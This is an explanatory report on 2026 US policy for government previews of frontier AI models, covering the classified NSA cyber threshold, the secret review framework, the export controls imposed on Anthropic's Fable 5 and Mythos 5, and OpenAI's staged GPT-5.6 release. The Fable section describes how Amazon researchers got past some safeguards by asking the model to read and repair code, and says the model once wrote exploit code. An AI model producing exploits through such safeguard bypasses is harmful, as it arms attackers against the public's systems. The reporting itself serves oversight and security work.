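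Section 3(a) requires a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (who advises the president on cyber policy), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

The order does not make quite clear what the Director determines. In the Federal Register text, the phrase about the Director's determination refers back to setting the threshold, so on a strict reading the Director decides what the threshold is but not which models meet it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, took it to mean that the Director also makes the final decision on each model. That is probably how it works in practice, since few people outside the NSA will have both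 the classified threshold and the test results to compare with it.

President Biden's 2023 order used a published threshold, a number of computing operations, so developers could work out for themselves whether they had to report. With a classified threshold, a developer has to ask. But computing power is a poor guide to hacking ability, and the NSA's benchmark at least measures what officials are worried about.

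Hickok accepted that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. But she objected that smaller companies, researchers and journalists could not know how officials had set the threshold or whether they applied it consistently. The order also requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Those omissions are harder to defend than the benchmark's secrecy, because the NSA could tell Congress how many models had passed the threshold without revealing any test questions.

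The threshold concerns only cyber capability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but was mediocre at hacking, would not be a covered frontier model. Weak safeguards or a tendency to act without authorisation would not qualify a model either. CAISI's separate testing agreements with developers do cover biological and chemical weapons.

One advantage of giving the NSA this job is that its staff know a great deal about how real attacks work. But the agency also wants to use the models itself. Its Director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads the military's Cyber Command, and he has set up a task force across both organisations to study how commercial models can run on their most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The NSA therefore has a reason to want early access even to a model that poses little danger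 to the public.

### Thirty days before what?

Under the voluntary framework in section 3(b), developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. They can also work with the government to select those partners.

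The government's 30 days run until the next trusted partners get the model, and ordinary customers may have to wait much longer. The order calls those partners "other" trusted partners because the government counts as one itself. Many reports wrongly described the period as 30 days before public release. O'Brien, in *Trump signs executive order*, wrote that the government could vet models "for up to a month before their public release". Semafor's *View*, a column on the secrecy of the framework, likewise described companies submitting models 30 days before releasing them.

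Suppose a developer gives the government the full 30 days and then lets trusted partners use the model for 45 days before everyone else. The 45 days are a made-up figure, because the order doesn't specify a length for that stage.

| Sample day | Step | Length stated in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | The developer asks whether the model is covered, and the government assesses it | None |
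| Day 0 | The government gets access to the covered model | Up to 30 days |
| Any time before day 30 | The developer and the government select trusted partners | None |
| Day 30 | Trusted partners get access | None |
| Day 75 | Broad release | None |

In this example, broad release comes on day 75, not on day 30 as a common misreading of the order would suggest. The order would equally allow release on day 31 or day 200. The only length it states, 30 days, is a maximum, so a developer could give the government a week of access. The 30 days count back from a date that the developer plans, so nothing in the order makes the developer wait if the testers have not finished.

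The government could ask for more than 30 days. Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the United States in court. If officials pressed a company for 60 days, it could refuse, but it could not sue them for exceeding the limit.

Section 3(c) of the order stops officials from using section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, but it does not affect their powers under other laws. Those powers include the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

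The order is vaguest about how the trusted partners are chosen. Developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select" them, in order to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't specify who makes the final decision if, for example, a developer wants to include a bank and officials object.

### Giving defenders a head start

The preview is meant to help people repair software before attackers have the same tools. For example, a water plant's operator or software supplier could use the model first.

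The trusted-partner stage matters most for this purpose, because most of the repairs would be made then, to the partners' own systems. The government's 30 days mainly give officials time to learn what is coming and protect their own networks. Reading the 30 days as the whole wait before public release therefore leaves no time for the partner stage.

The order also covers organisations that are unlikely to be chosen first as partners. Section 2(c) directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

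Finding flaws quickly creates more work for whoever has to check and fix them. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with help from the NSA, CISA and industry. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it, and companies take part voluntarily, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

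If five companies use AI to search the same popular program, they might all report the same flaw, along with several flaws that turn out not to exist. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse collects the reports, checks them and removes duplicates, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes. A report that meets CISA's standards then opens a case on VINCE, the platform CISA already used to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the clearinghouse is also supposed to get confirmed findings to software vendors and system operators faster so they can patch sooner.

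In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be a modest but real benefit to a small hospital with one IT employee and 40 urgent warnings, which needs to know which to deal with today. The hospital would still need someone to install the patches, because a clearinghouse can't do that.

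Gold Eagle and the preview are less closely connected than the order's stated purpose might suggest. National Law Review treated them as separate tracks, and the order does not require developers or trusted partners to report the flaws they find during a preview. Companies may hesitate to report them because a list of unpatched flaws is sensitive and sharing it could expose them to lawsuits.

A 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, protects companies that share such information, but when Gold Eagle started, the law's core protections were set to last only until 30 September 2026. The government had said that Gold Eagle required those protections, according to the non-profit Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the secrecy of the whole programme. On 30 October, officials still cited the act as a ground for withholding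 records in that case. Either the act was still in force, or they believed it still protected information that companies had already shared.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official told the press that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that people familiar with the plans expected it to mirror the evaluations already under way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when officials invited companies to a briefing on 4 August.

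The administration told the companies at the briefing that it would not publish the framework. Those present agreed to this, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

The best public account of the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to the press about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". If this is accurate, officials might be able to cover a model for reasons other than hacking, which would go beyond the order. It is too early to assume that they have done so, because Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, described the tests as cybersecurity assessments.

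The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, although the order does not distinguish between open and closed models. This fits badly with the aim of giving defenders a head start, because once an open model is released, attackers can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw it. The practical argument for the exclusion is that Chinese companies release strong open models and would not submit them to the NSA, so a preview would delay only American open models. Nvidia, the chipmaker, took part in the meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met Trump and the Commerce Secretary the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It is not known whether he influenced the decision.

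During the 30 days, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Axios also reported that officials asked for versions as close as possible to the public release. Testing a nearly finished model avoids the problem that CAISI's predecessor had with an early version of o1, which struggled to use its tools, but it leaves the developer less time to act on the findings.

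The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. A White House spokesperson later said that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

A columnist argued in Semafor that the framework is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. But Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy gives large companies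 an advantage because they are the ones that have read the rules.

There is good reason to keep the tests secret, but not most of the rules. Publishing how long officials may keep a model, or how a company can apply, would not help anyone attack a network.

### What the lawsuit brought out

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the identities of those taking part, and the legal authority the government was relying on. It sued the agencies on 1 September. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) claimed in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the process had no "legal authority of any kind".

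The order names no statute and relies on the president's general powers, but a president needs little authority to invite companies to volunteer. The question of legal authority becomes more serious if companies do not feel free to decline.

On 30 October the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirmed the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the index of withheld records, which came to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, so its descriptions deserve some caution, but they are specific:

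- a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft executive order dated 24 May, three days after Trump called off the signing, which the government offered as its record on legal authority;
- 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model".

The government withheld the framework partly under a national security exemption for classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's remark about unclassified material, and with the fact that officials went through the framework with invited companies in August. Some parts of the document may be classified and others not, but the government maintained that it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

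The 28 records are the best evidence of how partners are selected. The government said it withheld them because the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. So developers apparently propose customers and officials clear them, which gives the government a larger role than the word "collaborate" might suggest. The summary does not show whether officials ever rejected anyone.

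The records run from 25 June, the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a limited group, to 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing partners more than five weeks before they finished the framework.

### Who has taken part

The order does not require companies or the government to disclose who takes part or what the tests find. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework. Earlier that month, Allen wrote that the administration had not disclosed which companies were involved. According to Bot Mutiny, the government's letter of 30 October did not name them either. The 28 withheld records are messages to AI companies, so some developers have at least worked with officials on choosing partners. The companies at the August briefing agreed to the arrangement, but that does not show that any of them has handed over a model.

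The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event in Maryland on 27 August that the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models", as first reported by DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. He named no companies and did not confirm whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. He also did not make clear whether the voluntary scheme was fully running, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

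The goal of getting "all the models" is much broader than previewing covered ones, partly because the NSA wants to use AI in its own work. Under a separate national security directive from June, defence and intelligence agencies must get the most capable models to their staff quickly and avoid depending on a single supplier. Access could mean using a model on a company's servers, running it inside a government system or testing it against classified networks. Only some of these kinds of access would help the government determine whether a model is safe to release.

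### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. Cryptography scrambles information, such as bank transfers and military messages, so that only someone with the right key can read it. The Paypers reported that the agencies did not identify the affected systems. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded there was no immediate and widespread threat.

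The NSA sounded more worried in a separate notice the same day. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told agencies to isolate and monitor any national security systems they could not fix immediately. The two statements are compatible. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today still endangers information that must stay secret for 20 years.

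OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several other companies backed the government's call to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems used in encryption. The company said nobody could yet use the findings in a practical attack, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

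This is the kind of early warning a preview is supposed to provide, but it is weak evidence that the framework works. The agencies did not attribute the disclosures to the framework, and their joint statement built on a different order, Executive Order 14412, which concerns cryptography. Companies can also report a dangerous discovery without giving the government access to the model that made it.

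The case also shows that the useful length of a preview depends on what the model finds. A vendor may be able to patch an ordinary software flaw within the 30 days, but replacing a widely used form of encryption means changing hardware and software across the internet. Officials in the United States and elsewhere aim to finish that work by 2031.

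## How did Washington restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and on what authority?

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary previews, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department relied on export control law, which it had never before used against an AI model in this way. Anthropic had let the US government test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the department still imposed the controls. It lifted them after 18 days.

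### What the government saw before launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix security flaws.

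Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. It does not name the US agency involved or describe the agency's conclusions.

Anthropic's side gave two versions of how the government responded to the launch plan. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to the company who said officials had heard about the date several times and had not objected. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's stronger claim that it had "explicit approval".

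Administration officials complained in the same article that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. Multiple sources told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the government had made clear this launch would be the order's first test. It is unclear what passing would have involved, since the agencies had until 1 August to write the framework. Anthropic launched one week after Trump signed the order, while a full 30-day preview that began on the day of the signing would have lasted until 2 July.

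### The directive of 12 June

The complaint that set off the restriction came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with the White House about another matter. Officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every frontier model, not only Anthropic's. According to Axios, at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

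Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, one of them told Axios. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

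Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quoted the letter's main term, which required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees and applied until further notice. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

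### Why a ban on foreigners shut out Americans too

When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, even in conversation, the American deemed-export rule treats the release as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The rule makes sense for jet engine blueprints, for example, because a visiting engineer could study them in Ohio and build the engine at home.

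Lutnick's letter applied the same idea to using a model. Suppose a Canadian programmer works in Chicago on a temporary visa. If access to Fable counts as a release of technology, Anthropic exports Fable to Canada when Fable answers her question. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have prevented that export, because her address is American.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It would also have had to check people who were not its direct customers, because many businesses build its models into their own software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the controls could reach internal tools and automated agents that send requests to the models. Penalties applied from that evening, so a complete shutdown was the only safe way to comply.

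Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew this and wanted Fable off the market for Americans as well. The sequence of events supports that reading, since officials first asked Anthropic to take the models down and restricted foreign access only when it did not. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official also told reporters that the model had to stay locked down until the government's security apparatus was hardened. A ban on foreigners alone would have left part of that danger, because an American criminal could attack a government network too.

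### Two accounts of the reason

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, publicly gave the administration's account on Saturday 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration had then acted "reluctantly". In comments to Fox Business, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

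Anthropic denied refusing to fix anything. It said on 12 June that the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and repair its flaws, and that the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist Anthropic shared Amazon's report with, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask.

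Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted on 30 June, disclosed that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company's first statement had left this out, and it made the report more serious than that statement had suggested. But when Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, so they need independent confirmation, though anyone with the report could easily repeat them.

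The administration could have accepted those results and still had reason to worry, because Fable's underlying model was far better at hacking than the models Anthropic compared it with. A gap in its safeguards might therefore expose abilities that the others did not have. Anthropic replied that the gap allowed only low-risk tasks, which the company had blocked as a margin of safety around the dangerous ones. A government test could have settled the point, but the letter did not cite one.

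Officials may have had a second reason for the restrictions. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get its previous restricted model, Mythos Preview. According to Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, the company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had links to China. Someone close to Anthropic said that the company had quickly ended one telecommunications company's access at the government's request. The Post also reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

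*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one source who said that such suspicions were part of the reason for the June directive. Anthropic said the government never raised the issue, according to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). Still, the legal grounds in Lutnick's letter concern technology that ends up with foreign military intelligence, which fits a worry about China better than one about a jailbreak. The most likely explanation is that some officials already wanted controls and Amazon's report gave them an opportunity to impose them.

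Trump then undercut his own officials, saying in an interview released on 19 June that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see it as a security threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint way of judging which jailbreaks were serious.

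Washington first eased the restrictions on Friday 26 June, the day OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a limited group. In a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

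The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first. That order was reasonable if officials cared mainly about who used the model, because they could read a list of Mythos customers but had no such list for a public product.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after switching the model off. Anthropic said the same day that access to Mythos was restored too, but on 30 June it had been working with the government on extending Mythos to more Glasswing partners at home and abroad. The government may therefore have kept some say over Mythos customers after the licence requirement ended.

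To restore access to Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI considered the old safeguards that strong, its view is hard to reconcile with its own department's decision to restrict the model.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests in ordinary programming work, and it may have added little safety. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and Anthropic's own tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report and write the exploit.

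### Why a voluntary preview is hard to refuse

Commerce restricted the models despite the executive order's clause against mandatory licences. An official told Axios that any future model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Someone familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not dare to defy the White House.

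Export control is a powerful threat because Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company, without warning and with immediate effect, by sending it an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A chip company that receives one loses some foreign orders, but Anthropic lost the whole market for its best product, weeks after it had filed confidentially to go public.

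The government is also a large customer, and it had already used that position against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they could not agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which also kept its models out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the label in court. A White House official told Axios that the dispute had nothing to do with Fable, but it showed other developers that they could lose federal work if they refused the government's terms.

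A preview also lets officials object before launch, when a delay is less disruptive for the developer. If they object three days after release, the company has to withdraw a model its customers already depend on. That is a good commercial reason to accept a preview, but the Fable case weakens it, because the government had tested the safeguards and known the launch date and still intervened. Developers would have more reason to accept previews if a model that passed could stay on sale unless officials had new evidence of a serious danger. Officials might answer that Amazon's report was new evidence, and the two sides would again be arguing about how serious the danger was.

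In its 30 June post, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff during testing, and a large amount of computing power. It presented some of this as a continuation of earlier work. But the promises were probably not wholly voluntary, because Anthropic made them on the day it got its product back.

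Days before the directive, Amodei had argued that government should be able to block dangerous models after a third party assesses them, with protection against favouritism. The company complained about the lack of a fair process but did not dispute that government should have this power.

### Did Commerce have the authority?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a note by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

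The main objection is that using a model over the internet isn't an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that Fable users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, design or source code. Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. Its advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

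The government has three replies, which differ greatly in strength. The weakest relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so the danger is real. But in a similar case, the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

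A better reply is that the model's outputs may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools. Rozenshtein thought this arguably covered dangerous outputs, which users plainly do receive. However, the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Nearly everything Fable writes is harmless, so a total ban would make sense only if its safeguards could not separate out the dangerous part. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards could do this.

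The government's legal case is strongest for the model weights. They are the technology itself, so Commerce can plausibly control foreign employees' access to them. A narrow order covering only the weights would have had a good chance in court, but it would not have affected Fable's ordinary users, and it would have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from working on the fix.

Mayer Brown's lawyers also said the department had a factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported abilities. But they found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide. That requirement covers people, such as a Canadian bank clerk, who are unlikely to give the Russian army access to the models.

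### Notice and reasons

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice steps in the 2018 act, who had tested the model, whether rival models could do the same things, and what would get the restriction lifted. Lutnick's letter to the company had answered none of these questions.

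Commerce can reply that warning the public about a dangerous flaw might help someone exploit it, and that "is informed" letters exist for cases too urgent for rulemaking. The 2018 act also exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes agencies consult the public and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. That exemption makes it much harder to sue over the missing reasons. But it does not remove the steps that the 2018 act itself requires, and courts have generally still heard claims that officials exceeded a statute or violated the Constitution.

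The need for secrecy also doesn't fully explain why the government didn't give Anthropic the details. Anthropic had to fix the flaw, so the government could have shared them in confidence.

### Prior restraint and the Bernstein cases

A prior restraint is an order that stops speech before it happens, and American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". They noted that courts had previously treated published computer code as protected speech.

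The best-known of those rulings concerned encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge in California ruled the next year that source code is speech. By 1999 the Commerce Department had taken over the rules, and a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held, two to one, that they were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no guarantee of a prompt decision or court review.

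Lutnick's letter has the same defects. It set no standard for granting a licence and no deadline for a decision.

Anthropic's position differs from Bernstein's in other ways. He wanted to publish source code that other people could read and discuss, and the panel limited its ruling to code of that kind. Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret and sells a service. The government can argue that it restricted a tool for what it does, as it might restrict a lock-picking machine that also printed instructions. Critics of regulating Fable would reply that the tool's answers are words, which people use to learn and to write. But a court would first have to decide whose speech those words are. A customer who wants to receive information may have a stronger claim than Anthropic.

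The 1999 opinion is also a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, but the government then relaxed its encryption rules and the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court agreed in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the export rules. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington, DC, had rejected a similar challenge in *Karn v. Department of State*. Hoefer took the suits of the 1990s to have settled that the government can control intangible code, but they left the limits of that power open.

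### What the courts had not decided

Legion LegalTech, an American company with programmers in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June after losing access to Fable. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported Legion's claim that the directive went beyond the 2018 act. Legion also cited a ban on controlling "informational materials", but that ban is in a sanctions law that Lutnick had not relied on.

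Commerce lifted the controls one week after the suit was filed, before any court had decided whether access to a hosted model is an export, whether a rule about military intelligence in certain countries can support a worldwide ban, or whether Commerce had skipped steps that Congress required. The free speech question was just as unsettled, because the encryption cases concerned people who wanted to publish code.

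After lifting the controls, the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Courts are wary of that argument when an agency stops a practice only after being sued and could easily resume it. Legion could point to Lutnick's letter of 26 June, in which he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

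## How was GPT-5.6 previewed and released?

GPT-5.6 is a family of three OpenAI models. Sol is the most capable, Terra costs half as much as Sol to use, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI spent about a month previewing the models to US officials, released them to roughly 20 companies on 26 June 2026, and opened them to everyone on 9 July. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, OpenAI was the first American AI company the government had asked to restrict a model before launch.

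The limit on customers was new with GPT-5.6, but companies were already giving officials early access to their models. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* cited a New York Times report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all been doing so before Trump signed his order in June, and that Meta was the only holdout.

### From first preview to broad release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
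|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI starts previewing GPT-5.6 to the government |
| Early June | Altman meets White House officials |
| 3 June | Four private security-testing organisations get access |
| 24 June | Altman tells staff about the limited preview and discusses the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick |
| 25 June | Altman sends staff a memo, and the press reports the government's request |
| 26 June | About 20 companies get access |
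| 7 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI announces the date |
| 9 July | Broad release |

Lutnick's call to Altman shows how unsettled the process was. Two White House offices had asked for the limited launch, and OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported in *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* that Lutnick then called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. A source gave Axios a similar account, saying Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

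So OpenAI could satisfy the White House offices and still have a problem with the Commerce Department, which had forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline 12 days earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its first customers two days after the call. Neither report says whether more agencies signed off in those two days or whether Lutnick accepted the limited launch instead.

On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the green light for a broad launch after more testing and meetings. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that CAISI did the testing and that OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. A White House official objected to the words "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

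The official was right that the law does not impose a licence, since the June order rules out using it that way, but the statement is hard to believe as a description of what happened. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders. OpenAI also announced its launch date late on the same day that the source described the clearance, which suggests it had been waiting for an answer.

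### The first 20 customers

OpenAI did not name the companies or say what kinds of organisations they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website. The companies used the models through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or through OpenAI's API, which lets developers build a model into their own software. The models were not yet available to ChatGPT users. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that the companies could also use the models through Amazon's Bedrock platform.

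Whether officials approved these companies or only knew their names matters most for companies added after the first twenty. If OpenAI only had to share names, it could add a company at any time and tell officials afterwards. If officials had to approve each name, a new company would have to wait for an answer, and an official could keep it out by refusing or not replying.

The evidence, including Altman's memo as reported by Schwartz and colleagues, suggests that the government approved each customer. Axios reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected this, so the idea probably came from officials. The government withheld emails about "cleared" partners from Protect Democracy. Those emails start on the same day as the memo, but they might concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, because on 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of organisations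 to use that model.

OpenAI's phrase "shared with the government" is consistent with all this, because OpenAI did share the names. The phrase leaves out what officials did with them. OpenAI was about to argue publicly against government control of access, and it may not have wanted to draw attention to how much control it had accepted.

OpenAI expected to add more companies the following week, but it is unclear how many it added before 7 July. That evening it announced that it was "expanding preview access globally now", according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The word "globally" suggests that the first group was mostly or entirely American, as does OpenAI's complaint on 26 June that the process kept its best tools from "global partners".

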